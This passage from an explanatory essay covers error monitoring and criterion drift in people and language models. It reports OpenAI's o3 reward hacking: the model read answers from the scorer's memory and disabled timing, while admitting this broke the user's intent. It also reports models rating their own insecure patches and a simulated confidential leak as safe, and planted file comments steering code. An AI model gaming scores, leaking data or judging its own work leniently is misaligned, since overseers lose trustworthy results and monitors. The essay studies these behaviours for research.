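Researchers looked for signs of this inside the network by drawing an attribution graph, a map of the internal components that contribute to an output. They traced the answer to a component that promotes "48", which was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. They also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. One of its descriptions was of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Oracles can make things up, as other language models can, but this description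 was consistent with the graph. Both analyses concern a single transcript, and the card contains no result on whether switching off the "48" component would have let the model write 24.

The formula for conflict may explain why the model might notice its error only after making it. If the memorised answer has an activation of 0.9 just before the model writes the number, and the calculated answer has 0.1, the conflict is low. The contradiction becomes obvious once the model has written 48, much as conflict in the brain is thought to peak after a person presses the wrong key. This is only a guess, because Anthropic has not published the probabilities of the two answers at that point.

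The model's complaints could also have made the problem worse. Each time it wrote that it kept typing 48, it added another 48 to the text it was using to predict the next token. Sinha and colleagues found that models become less accurate when their context contains more of their own errors. The effect would resemble Wegner's theory in that watching for the error helps to produce it, but the cause would be the visible text rather than a hidden search.

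Anthropic also examined features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. A feature that represents panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, and another that represents frustration was active in some cases. However, high activity in either feature does not prove that a model is thrashing. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning without any expressed distress, and Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5% of training episodes. The frustration feature was also active when the model, while trying to evaluate an integral, kept deriving I = I and exclaimed that it had found another tautology.

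In interviews before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 said that answer thrashing was a plausible candidate for a bad experience, because the model knows what is right and can't act on it. This describes the failure well, but it is weak evidence about how the failure feels, if it feels like anything, because the model doesn't remember its training episodes and Anthropic had shown it drafts of the system card in some of the interviews.

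### The revised explanation

Two months later, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic partly withdrew the first explanation. The newer model also thrashed on problems without a mislabelled answer and on variable names in code. It would write the wrong name, recognise the mistake and repeat it. Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, including wrong training answers.

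The revision makes the problem seem more ordinary. Someone who has moved house may write her old postcode while thinking of the new one, even though nobody ever rewarded her for the mistake. The revision also means that correcting the labels in the training data would not remove every case.

A model can override its own work with memorised text without any struggle. In a test of programming ability, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the official one at the end and reproduced some of its code exactly. The recalled code was correct, so there was no error to notice. Memorised text causes visible thrashing only when it contradicts something the model has worked out.

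Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave a correct response, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items.

The researchers also averaged emotion vector readings over 40 examples. The readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. The readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. Both sets of readings followed the error closely, as the error-related brain response does.

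The vectors' effect on the outcome is unclear. They may respond to the error itself or to the angry text that the model writes about it. Their sharp rise at the first wrong answer somewhat favours the first interpretation if the complaints came later, but an average over 40 cases can blur the order of events. Anthropic doesn't report adding or removing these vectors during thrashing, so nobody knows whether a calmer model would have recovered sooner.

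### Thrashing outside training, and ordinary indecision

Anthropic expected answer thrashing to be negligible in ordinary use, but something similar occurred in deployed copies of a later model, Claude Mythos 5. According to that model's card (June 2026), Anthropic had been developing a safeguard against the model's use in building competing AI systems. The safeguard changed the model's capabilities while it was running, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress that the company compares to answer thrashing. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic soon replaced it with one that passes such requests to another model.

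The developers interfered with the model's computation and a pattern like thrashing followed, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on the cause. The result suggests that memorised text isn't necessary, and that a conflict between what the model works out and what it can write may be enough. But the card includes no transcripts or rates for these episodes, so readers can't judge how closely they resembled thrashing.

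A model that keeps changing its answer may be thrashing, or it may not know which answer is right. A student who switches between B and C because both look plausible has a different problem from one who knows the answer is B and keeps ticking C. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic measures something closer to the first student's problem, which it calls sustained uncertainty, by counting responses in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. Mythos 5.1 did this less often than any other model in the comparison.

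The same card reports that highly uncertain responses with repeated changes of mind are 3 to 5 times more likely to express distress. Anthropic estimates that only about 1% of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks, and the rest from tasks that were hard to do or verify. These figures don't show whether indecision causes the distress, since a hard task could cause both. Distress and indecision also don't always increase together. During its training, Mythos 5 had more outbursts of frustration than Claude Opus 4.8 but didn't show the same anxious uncertainty.

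Counting changes of mind doesn't show whether the checks were useful. A model that goes from a wrong answer to a right one and stays there has corrected itself, but one that changes its answer eleven times and happens to stop at the right one has probably been lucky. A better measure would record whether each change was from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and whether the model had already stated a valid reason for the other answer.

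### When models correct themselves without feedback

Early evidence suggested that models struggle to correct themselves when nobody points out a mistake and no program tests the result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and improve its answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. The model must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so its main problem was telling them apart, and pushing such a model to correct itself more would make its answers worse.

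*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) shows that a model can fail to correct an error it has the knowledge to recognise. Tsui placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models tested, most of which had no special training in reasoning, failed on average to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap.

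"Wait" had its effect without giving any hint about what was wrong, so the models could evidently find the error once they began to look, but they didn't start looking by themselves. This failure occurs at an earlier stage than answer thrashing, in which the model has already found the error. Telling a thrashing model to wait would presumably achieve little, since it already interrupts itself constantly. Tsui suggests that the models rarely pause because the example answers they learned from seldom contain a mistake followed by its correction.

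Models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct final answers, do interrupt themselves. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that an early version of its R1 model began to re-examine its steps without being shown examples. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training, but it was also learning other things, so re-examination may not explain the gain. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found similar self-reflection in models before any such training, without clear evidence that answers containing it were more accurate.

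Recovery from thrashing is more direct evidence from 2026, because the model replaced a known error with the correct answer without intervention from a user or test. The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which describes thrashing as a rare event in training and doesn't say how the cases where the model recovered differed from those where it gave up.

Even capable reasoning models don't use all the information they have about their own errors. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a probe to judge from a model's activations whether an intermediate answer was correct. The probe was accurate, often even before the model had finished writing the answer. The models still kept reasoning after they had reached the right result. When the researchers used the probe to decide when to stop, the models used 24% fewer tokens and were no less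 accurate. As with Rubin and colleagues' probes, the information could be present without the network itself monitoring it, but the token savings show that the models weren't using information reliable enough to guide when they stopped.

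## Drift in the criteria of evaluation

An editor can let more errors through as the day goes on, even if she corrects every one she notices, because she may come to need more evidence before she counts something as an error. This is criterion drift, an unintended change in a judge's threshold over time. In the earlier example with 200 answers, a system lowered its threshold for marking its answers "sure". Drift can also make people and models that check finished work more lenient or more severe.

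Other changes can leave more errors in the final text. If the editor has lost sensitivity, she passes more bad sentences and also queries more good ones. If she has changed her standard for a reason, such as the publisher now accepting split infinitives, she could say what changed and would judge the earlier pages by the new rule too. She may also see that a date is wrong and leave it because the printer is waiting, but then her threshold for calling it wrong hasn't moved.

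One way to check whether an editor's criterion has drifted is to slip some of the pages she read in the morning into her afternoon pile. If she passes sentences she queried in the morning and can't say why she queried them, her criterion has probably drifted. If she erratically passes some sentences she had queried and queries others she had passed, a loss of sensitivity is more likely. If she passes a sentence but calls it wrong when asked, she knows the criterion and isn't applying it.

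### A reviewer that misses more and looks better

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 items of its own work, 100 of them flawed. Its criterion for "flawed" is c, and its two error rates are

share of flawed items missed = Φ(c − d′/2)

share of sound items flagged = Φ(−c − d′/2)

The function Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence to flag an item. Psychologists call this a stricter or more conservative criterion, even though it makes the review more lenient.

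The table shows the effect of c drifting from 0 to 0.75. The last column shows a reviewer that misses just as many flaws because its sensitivity has fallen.

| Measure | At the start | After criterion drift | After loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Flawed items missed, of 100 | 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Sound items flagged, of 900 | 143 | 36 | 361 |
| Items flagged in total | 227 | 96 | 421 |
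| Correct judgments | 84% | 92% | 60% |
| Flagged items that are flawed | 37% | 62% | 14% |
| Passed items that are flawed | 2.1% | 4.4% | 6.9% |

The reviewer that has drifted misses two and a half times as many flaws, but most of the figures a manager would see have improved. It makes fewer wrong judgments overall, and its flags are more often right. It also flags fewer items, so the work may seem to have got better. The 24 additional missed flaws show up only if someone checks the items that passed or those items fail later. A loss of sensitivity is much easier to notice, because the reviewer flags hundreds of sound items.

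Rewarding the reviewer for accuracy would push it further in the same direction. If a missed flaw costs k times as much as a false alarm, the criterion with the lowest total cost is

c = ln(9/k) / d′

where 9 is the ratio of sound to flawed items. Counting both mistakes equally gives a criterion of about 1.10. The reviewer would then be right 93% of the time and miss 54 of the 100 flaws. The original criterion of 0 is best when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The drift to 0.75 does more harm than good once a miss costs more than about 4.4 times as much.

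### Long watches

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes, with a clear decline after the first half hour. In one of his tasks, people watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention did not. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the decades of research that followed.

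A drop in the number of detected signals can mean either that sensitivity has fallen or that the criterion has risen. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025) that false alarms distinguish the two, because they become more common when sensitivity falls and less common when the criterion rises.

The evidence for a rising criterion is consistent. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion rose while d′ did not fall. In 1977 John Swets concluded from dozens of experiments that the criterion regularly gets stricter during a watch and often accounts for the whole decline. When d′ fell significantly, the drop was about 20%. Raja Parasuraman had people listen for either a tone hidden in noise or a slight increase in the loudness of a repeated tone. Hits and false alarms fell in all four versions of the task, but d′ fell only when the sounds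 came quickly and people had to compare each one with their memory of the usual loudness.

Researchers still dispute whether sensitivity also falls more generally. Judi See and colleagues found in a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions that it fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later argued that many such results are artefacts, because watchers in modern experiments raise almost no false alarms.

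The estimated d′ can fall when only the criterion, c, has moved. Suppose a watcher's true d′ is 4 throughout a session, and each half of the session contains 100 signals and 900 other events. In the first half c is 1, and she detects 84 signals and raises one false alarm. In the second half c is 1.5, and she detects 69 signals and raises no false alarms. Because z(0) is infinite, researchers commonly count zero false alarms as half of one. The estimated d′ then falls from about 4.1 to 3.8.

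Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact but reject the conclusion that sensitivity never falls. The measured loss may also arise because people stop watching for a while. Someone who daydreams for a minute detects nothing and reports nothing, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses rather than for a loss of sensitivity.

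A rising criterion may also be a form of learning. In an analysis of 30 studies, the psychologist Angus Craig found support for the idea that people expect too many signals at first and then adjust their rate of reports to the number that appear. The reviewer in the example would do the same if it started with an estimate that half its items were flawed. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, its best criterion would be 0 under that estimate and 1.10 once the estimate fell to the true share of one in ten. The rise could therefore be statistically justified even though nobody had decided on it.

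*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes a different view, in which motivation and effort, not tired senses, make people more conservative. On either explanation, time on the task is enough to produce the shift, even if the experimenter does nothing to frighten people. But long watches are tedious and demanding, and Joel Warm and colleagues argued in 2008 that people find them stressful. Stress and time therefore increase together in an ordinary vigilance experiment, and researchers can't tell from a rise in the criterion which of them caused it.

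### Rare targets

Airport screeners and radiologists face a similar problem, since nearly all the images they see are harmless. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that rarity makes such searches disturbingly inaccurate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when the share of simulated bags containing a target falls from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that people miss roughly quadruples. In a screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

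People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because their criterion for reporting one shifts. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets and searches in which about half the displays contained one. Rarity made people less willing to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations (g = −1.80). The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

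The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, possibly because small effects were harder to publish. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had enough data to include.

People can miss a target without having judged the evidence too weak. After pressing "absent" hundreds of times in a row, they may press it out of habit before they have finished looking. They catch some of these mistakes if they can take back their last response, so part of the problem is a slip they can notice. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) go further in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, for which they tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the displays. If they are right, telling people to report weaker evidence would do little to help when their minds are wandering.

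These experiments vary how often a target appears, and most don't try to stress participants. Time limits are the closest they come to pressure. Caruso and colleagues compared searches with no time limit, a limit of 8 to 12 seconds, and a limit of less than 6 seconds, and found no reliable difference in the size of the criterion shift. This is weak evidence that pressure doesn't matter, because searches with tight limits often used simpler displays, which may have offset the effect of hurrying.

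### Concepts that expand as examples become rare

Rarity can also move the criterion the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue. After the first 200 dots, the experimenters made blue ones rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students called dots blue that they would have rejected at the start. The other students' judgments of the same colours hardly changed.

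As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue. They did this even when they were told that blue dots would become rarer, told to be consistent, or paid for consistency. When blue dots became more common, judgments shifted the other way. In an experiment with 800 computer-generated faces, people began to see more neutral faces as threatening when threatening ones became rare. In the last experiment, people reviewed 240 research proposals, and those who saw fewer and fewer unethical ones began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved earlier.

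The blue-dot experiment is close to a pure case of criterion drift, since the experimenters compared early and late judgments of the same stimuli, and people's standards shifted even when they tried to keep them constant. The experimenters varied only how often blue dots appeared, not stress. The results don't show whether the dots came to look bluer or people only became readier to call them blue.

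Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict with the research on rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that the usual shift towards "absent" was larger when people were told after every trial whether they were right. They attribute this to feedback repeatedly confirming that there was nothing to find, so people stop expecting targets. Without feedback, someone who has answered "not blue" fifty times may begin to doubt her idea of blue and broaden it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) also describes rarity as biasing people in opposite directions, depending on whether they get feedback.

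Concepts expand less reliably outside tasks like Levari's. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online experiment in which volunteers judged images of skin lesions. With feedback, they became more conservative when disease was rare. Without feedback, this effect disappeared and may have reversed slightly, but the reversal wasn't statistically significant. Drift can also outlast its cause, since people who had just seen few diseased lesions, with feedback, stayed more conservative in the next block of images.

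A programmer who reviews her own code could become too lenient or too strict as her mistakes become rarer. If her code almost always passes automatic tests, she may stop looking for flaws. If she never learns which of her doubts were justified, she may start to treat harmless oddities as bugs.

A small artificial network drifted only in the first direction. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), trained a network that reads inputs in sequence to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. When they tested it on data in which that category was rare, it correctly identified only 61% of the rare cases but nearly all of the common ones. They present this as the opposite of the human effect. But the network had learned from correct labels, which are a kind of feedback, so it may be closer to the people who miss rare targets than to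 Levari's students. The network had a single hidden unit, so the result is little evidence of how a language model would behave.

### Normalization of deviance

Organisations can drift as well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found damage to such a ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow for any. They investigated, calculated that the ring could survive worse, and accepted the damage. As later flights caused more damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

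In Vaughan's account, people followed the safety rules and believed that each decision was sound, but those decisions together led to a standard that hardly anyone would have accepted at the start. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, had criticised the agency in 1986 for treating earlier safe flights as evidence that the risk was small. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the second will be safe.

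The case differs from the dots in that the engineers wrote down a reason for each change, so no single step was drift in the strict sense. But nobody decided on the total distance from the original standard. The safe landings resemble the feedback in the search experiments, since each one confirmed that there had been nothing to worry about. However, one organisation's history can't separate a change in criterion from low sensitivity, and the engineers may also have understood the joint too poorly to tell dangerous damage from harmless damage.

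The space agency was under pressure because it had promised more flights than it could easily deliver, and Vaughan describes how competition for money and time shaped what people saw as normal. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them after the agency objected. That evening looks more like pressure on a decision than drift, because the engineers still recognised the danger and said so. Vaughan's history makes it plausible that years of pressure helped lower the standard, but there is no similar organisation without that pressure for comparison.

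### The hungry judges

The best-known claim that tired people change their standards comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges decided about 65% of cases in the prisoner's favour at the start of a session and nearly none by the end. The share returned to about 65% after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, so they increasingly chose the easier option of leaving things as they were.

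That interpretation requires the early and late cases to be alike, but Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard showed the same year that these cases differed. Staff told them that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within a session. In additional data they collected, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

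Andreas Glöckner raised a different objection in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who doesn't want to start a long case just before lunch will take a short one, which is more likely to end in a refusal. In Glöckner's simulations, this planning produced part of the decline without any change in how the judges weighed a case. The psychologist Daniël Lakens added in 2017 that the effect, at about two standard deviations, was too large to believe. If hunger affected people that much, he argued, everyone would have noticed long ago and organised working life around it.

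Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen reported in 2023 that Muslim judges in Pakistan and India became more lenient during the Ramadan fast. The religious meaning of the fast may matter more than the hunger, but the result still counts against a simple rule that hunger makes judges harsher.

Even without these objections, the Israeli data could not show criterion drift with confidence. Nobody knows which prisoners should have received parole, so the rulings can be used to calculate an approval rate but not rates of hits or false alarms. The researchers also didn't measure the judges' hunger, fatigue or stress, so the study is poor evidence that any of these shifts a criterion.

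### Standards that take shape during grading

People who evaluate language models often don't know what they want until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar et al. (2024) built a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a model's output and check whether automatic graders apply them as intended. They found that users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helped them define the criteria. They call this "criteria drift".

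Drift in the criteria of evaluation is a change in what an evaluator counts as evidence. Criterion drift, despite the similar name, is a change in how willing the evaluator is to say "bad" on the same evidence. For example, someone grading summaries of medical notes might begin with the rule that a summary must be accurate. After ten summaries, she sees that some include the patient's name, and she adds a rule against it. She has a good reason for the change, but she needs to regrade the first ten to keep her standard consistent. Otherwise, two identical summaries may get different grades because she graded one before adding the rule.

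The two kinds of change can also be hard to tell apart. A grader who stops objecting to long summaries may have realised that doctors need the detail, or she may have got used to length after reading fifty of them. Asking her for a reason may not settle the question, since she may confabulate one. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira observed that some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs that users had seen, which fits both explanations. Their finding concerns experience with the material, so it isn't evidence about stress.

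### Leniency towards a model's own work

Language models now often do the grading, and a coding agent may review its own changes before anyone else sees them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models judge an action differently when it appears to be their own. In the baseline, the action came in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own reply, and the model rated it either in that reply or in the next turn. The experimenters could show the same patch in each format and so compare ratings of identical work.

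Models rated work as safer and more correct when it seemed to be their own. In one setting, comments planted in a program's files led the model to write insecure code. The model was then five times more likely to approve the patch in the same conversation than in a new one. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but as 0 when it had just carried out the leak. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

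Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. Average ratings stayed within about half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias arose when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and it was usually strongest when the model had actually written the patch. Giving one model more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias. This bias differs from ordinary self-preference, in which a model chooses its own answer over a rival's and may be right because its answer is better.

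When the models rated their own patches, they lost sensitivity as well as becoming more lenient. If a model had simply added two points to every rating of its own work, it would still have ranked good patches above bad ones as reliably as before. Khullar and colleagues checked the ranking with patches that either passed or failed a set of tests. In the baseline, a working patch had a 99% chance of receiving a higher rating than a failing one. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch in the next turn and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, d′ would have fallen from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. The ranking became less reliable because the models inflated their ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones.

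When the monitor rated another model's patches in the same formats, the figure stayed at 99%. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work could therefore choose a threshold that fails when the monitor rates its own work.

The bias is present as soon as the model has acted, so it isn't drift, but it could cause drift if an agent reviews more and more of its own earlier decisions in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions. To look for drift there, an experimenter could have a model judge the same items early and late, once in a single long conversation and once in separate new ones. If its threshold rose only in the long conversation, the accumulated text would be the cause. The experimenter would also need to vary the order of good and bad items, because a judge that has just read twenty poor answers may rate a mediocre one more highly.

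### Cheating against a known standard

A model can also recognise that its work fails the standard and submit it anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 got impossibly high scores on programming tasks. In one task, METR, which tests what AI models can do, asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. It also disabled the mechanism for measuring the real running time.

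METR then asked o3 10 times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR asked in the same conversation as the plan, where Khullar and colleagues would expect a model to judge its own work too leniently, so the consistent "no" is fairly strong evidence that o3 could apply the standard when asked. If its criterion had drifted, o3 would have answered "yes" at least some of the time. The failure here was that o3 did not act on its judgment. Anthropic's experiments with the "desperate" vector included no question like METR's.

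On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. It may have misunderstood those tasks, applied a looser standard or judged its own plan too favorably. Showing the same plan to the model in a new conversation would help separate these explanations. If it then answered that the user would not want the plan, the original conversation had affected its judgment, but if its answer stayed the same, a misunderstanding would be more likely.

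Reminding the model of the standard had very little effect. When METR added instructions to one task, such as not to cheat or to solve it in the intended way, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, though the model may have recognised the scenario as artificial. Cheating rates varied widely between tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run of one task in another collection. In that task, the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have made cheating easier or suggested the idea.

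METR traces the model's cheating to training that rewards high scores, and doesn't claim that the model was under strain. Its human testers could also earn more money with higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. An incentive to cheat therefore doesn't by itself explain how often the model cheated.

### Whether stress causes drift

No experiment described here shows that stress makes a criterion drift. There is much better evidence that time, frequency and feedback do, and they affect people who are calm or bored. The closest evidence for stress is perhaps the finding that loud noise made people's confidence ratings more extreme, but narrowed attention could also explain that result.

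The experiments on acute stress found no clear difference in average confidence, which is a little evidence against a large effect. But confidence in an answer is only one kind of criterion, and the averages covered whole sessions, so they would not have shown a threshold that moved up in the first half and down in the second.

A direct test would need two groups that review the same items for the same length of time, with equally many flaws and the same feedback, while only one group is under stress. The effect of stress on drift is then

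(c late − c early) under stress − (c late − c early) without stress

If this difference is zero, stress has not added to the drift, even if the criterion moved a long way in both groups. If the stressed group starts with a higher criterion and stays there, stress has shifted the criterion without making it drift. The experimenter would also have to calculate d′ for each half and include enough borderline items to keep false alarms well above zero.

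The same design would work for a language model, with an added "desperate" vector or a threat of replacement as the stressor. Khullar and colleagues came close to this in a simulated company where the model faced replacement, but they varied who seemed to have taken the action, not the threat. An experimenter could run the simulation with and without the threat, and have the model rate the same set of leaks and harmless emails early and late in each run. Having the model rate them again in a new conversation would show whether any change came from the threat or from the model's tendency to judge its own recent actions leniently.

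## Challenge, suggestion and training pressure on self-reports

People sometimes try to move a judge's threshold, which can also drift without such pressure. A detective may tell a suspect that a witness saw her, or a user may tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong. People and models often change their answers in response, as they should if the objection is right. Training can also change a model's self-reports.

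### Answers, confidence and reports about oneself

Suppose a pupil works out that 17 × 6 is 102, and her teacher asks whether she is sure. She may change her answer to 112. She may keep 102 but feel less certain. Or she may keep both her answer and her confidence but change what she says about herself, for instance by claiming she only guessed. Answers, confidence and self-reports can change separately, so an experiment on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

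A student may also change her answer without changing her mind. If she says 112 to please the teacher but would still write 102 at home, only her report has changed. If she now believes 112, her state has changed too. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a second measure of her state that the pressure doesn't affect. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had groups of actors give obviously wrong answers about the length of a line. The one real participant in each group went along with them about a third of the time, but did so much less often when he could write his answer in private, so most of the conformity was in the report.

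With a language model, researchers can repeat a question in a new conversation, measure the probabilities of the possible answers, use a probe to examine the model's internal activations, or observe what the model chooses when nobody asks about its preferences.

| Report under pressure | Second reading of the state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | Compliance |
| Changes | Changes in the same way | Persuasion, for good or bad reasons |
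| Stays the same | Changes | The report misses or conceals the change |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The pressure had no visible effect |

The second reading can also be misleading. For example, starting a new conversation removes the pressure, but also any good argument that came with it.

### False confessions to a key press

In *The social psychology of false confessions* (1996), Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel recorded what students said about their own actions, both under pressure and away from it. Each student typed letters read aloud by an actor posing as another participant. The experimenter had warned the student not to touch the Alt key, because the program would crash and the data would be lost. After a minute the computer stopped working, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All 75 students were innocent, and at first they denied pressing it.

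The actor read the letters either slowly, at 43 a minute, or quickly, at 67. After the accusation, the actor said either that she had seen the student press the key or that she had not seen what happened. The experimenter then asked the student to sign a confession, which would lead to a phone call from the professor in charge. Outside the room, a second actor asked what had happened, and the researchers noted whether the student said without qualification that she had pressed the key. Finally, the experimenter asked the student to reconstruct how and when she had pressed it.

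| Condition | Signed the confession | Told a stranger they had done it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

The conversation with the stranger is a second measure of what the student believed, since she had little reason to please someone who wasn't accusing her. In the slow condition without a witness, a third of the students signed but none told the stranger that they were guilty, so they seem to have signed only to comply. With a fast pace and a witness, everyone signed and about two thirds seemed to believe they were guilty. A third also confabulated details, such as which part of the hand had hit the key.

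Speed probably mattered because it weakened the students' own evidence about what they had typed. Someone typing 67 letters a minute can't keep track of every finger, so she has less reason to trust her own denial over a witness's account. Believing the accusation was therefore partly reasonable. Inventing details is harder to defend, because the witness hadn't supplied them.

Other laboratories have repeated the main result. Robert Horselenberg and colleagues got 82% of 34 students to sign in 2003, although a confession would cost them money. In the same year, Allison Redlich and Gail Goodman found that teenagers signed more often than young adults. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Steven Frenda and colleagues falsely accused people of pressing a forbidden key. After a single request, 50% of those who had stayed awake all night signed a confession, compared with 18% of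 those who had slept. A signature alone doesn't show whether the tired people had become less sure of what they had done or only more willing to give in.

All these experiments used a small slip that anyone could make without noticing, whereas people usually know whether they have committed a crime such as robbery. In 2005, Melissa Russano and colleagues therefore accused students of deliberately helping another person with a problem they were supposed to solve alone. Some of the students had done this and others had not. Without special tactics, 46% of the guilty students and 6% of the innocent ones confessed. When the experimenter played down the offence and offered a deal, 87% of the guilty students and 43% of the innocent ones confessed.

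If we treat a confession as a "yes" in signal detection theory, d′ barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.30, while the criterion c fell from 0.83 to −0.48. The students presumably knew whether they had helped, so the tactics mostly lowered their threshold for confessing. Confessions still became much weaker evidence of guilt, because guilty students went from being nearly eight times as likely to confess as innocent ones to only twice as likely.

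### Suggestibility and feedback in witnesses

People differ in how readily they accept what an interviewer implies. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published a scale to measure this in 1984. The interviewer reads out a story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of which are misleading, such as a question about the colour of a car when the story had no car in it. Whatever the person answers, the interviewer then tells her firmly that she has made mistakes and must try again. The Yield score counts the misleading questions she accepted at first, and the Shift score counts the answers she changed after the criticism. The two are scored separately because someone who rejects misleading questions may still change her answers when criticised.

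Feedback can also change how people remember their own confidence. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998) showed people a video of a crime and then a set of photographs that did not include the culprit, so everyone who chose a photograph was wrong. Some of them were then told that they had identified the suspect. They later remembered being more certain of their choice than people who weren't told this, and also remembered getting a better view of the culprit and paying closer attention to his face. The feedback came after the choice, so it can't have affected how certain they were when they chose. Only a confidence rating taken before the feedback would have shown their original certainty.

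### Criticism and attachment to a first answer

A language model can't remember an answer that isn't in its context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this to run an experiment that would be impossible with people. They asked a model a question, measured its confidence, and could then hide its answer before challenging it.

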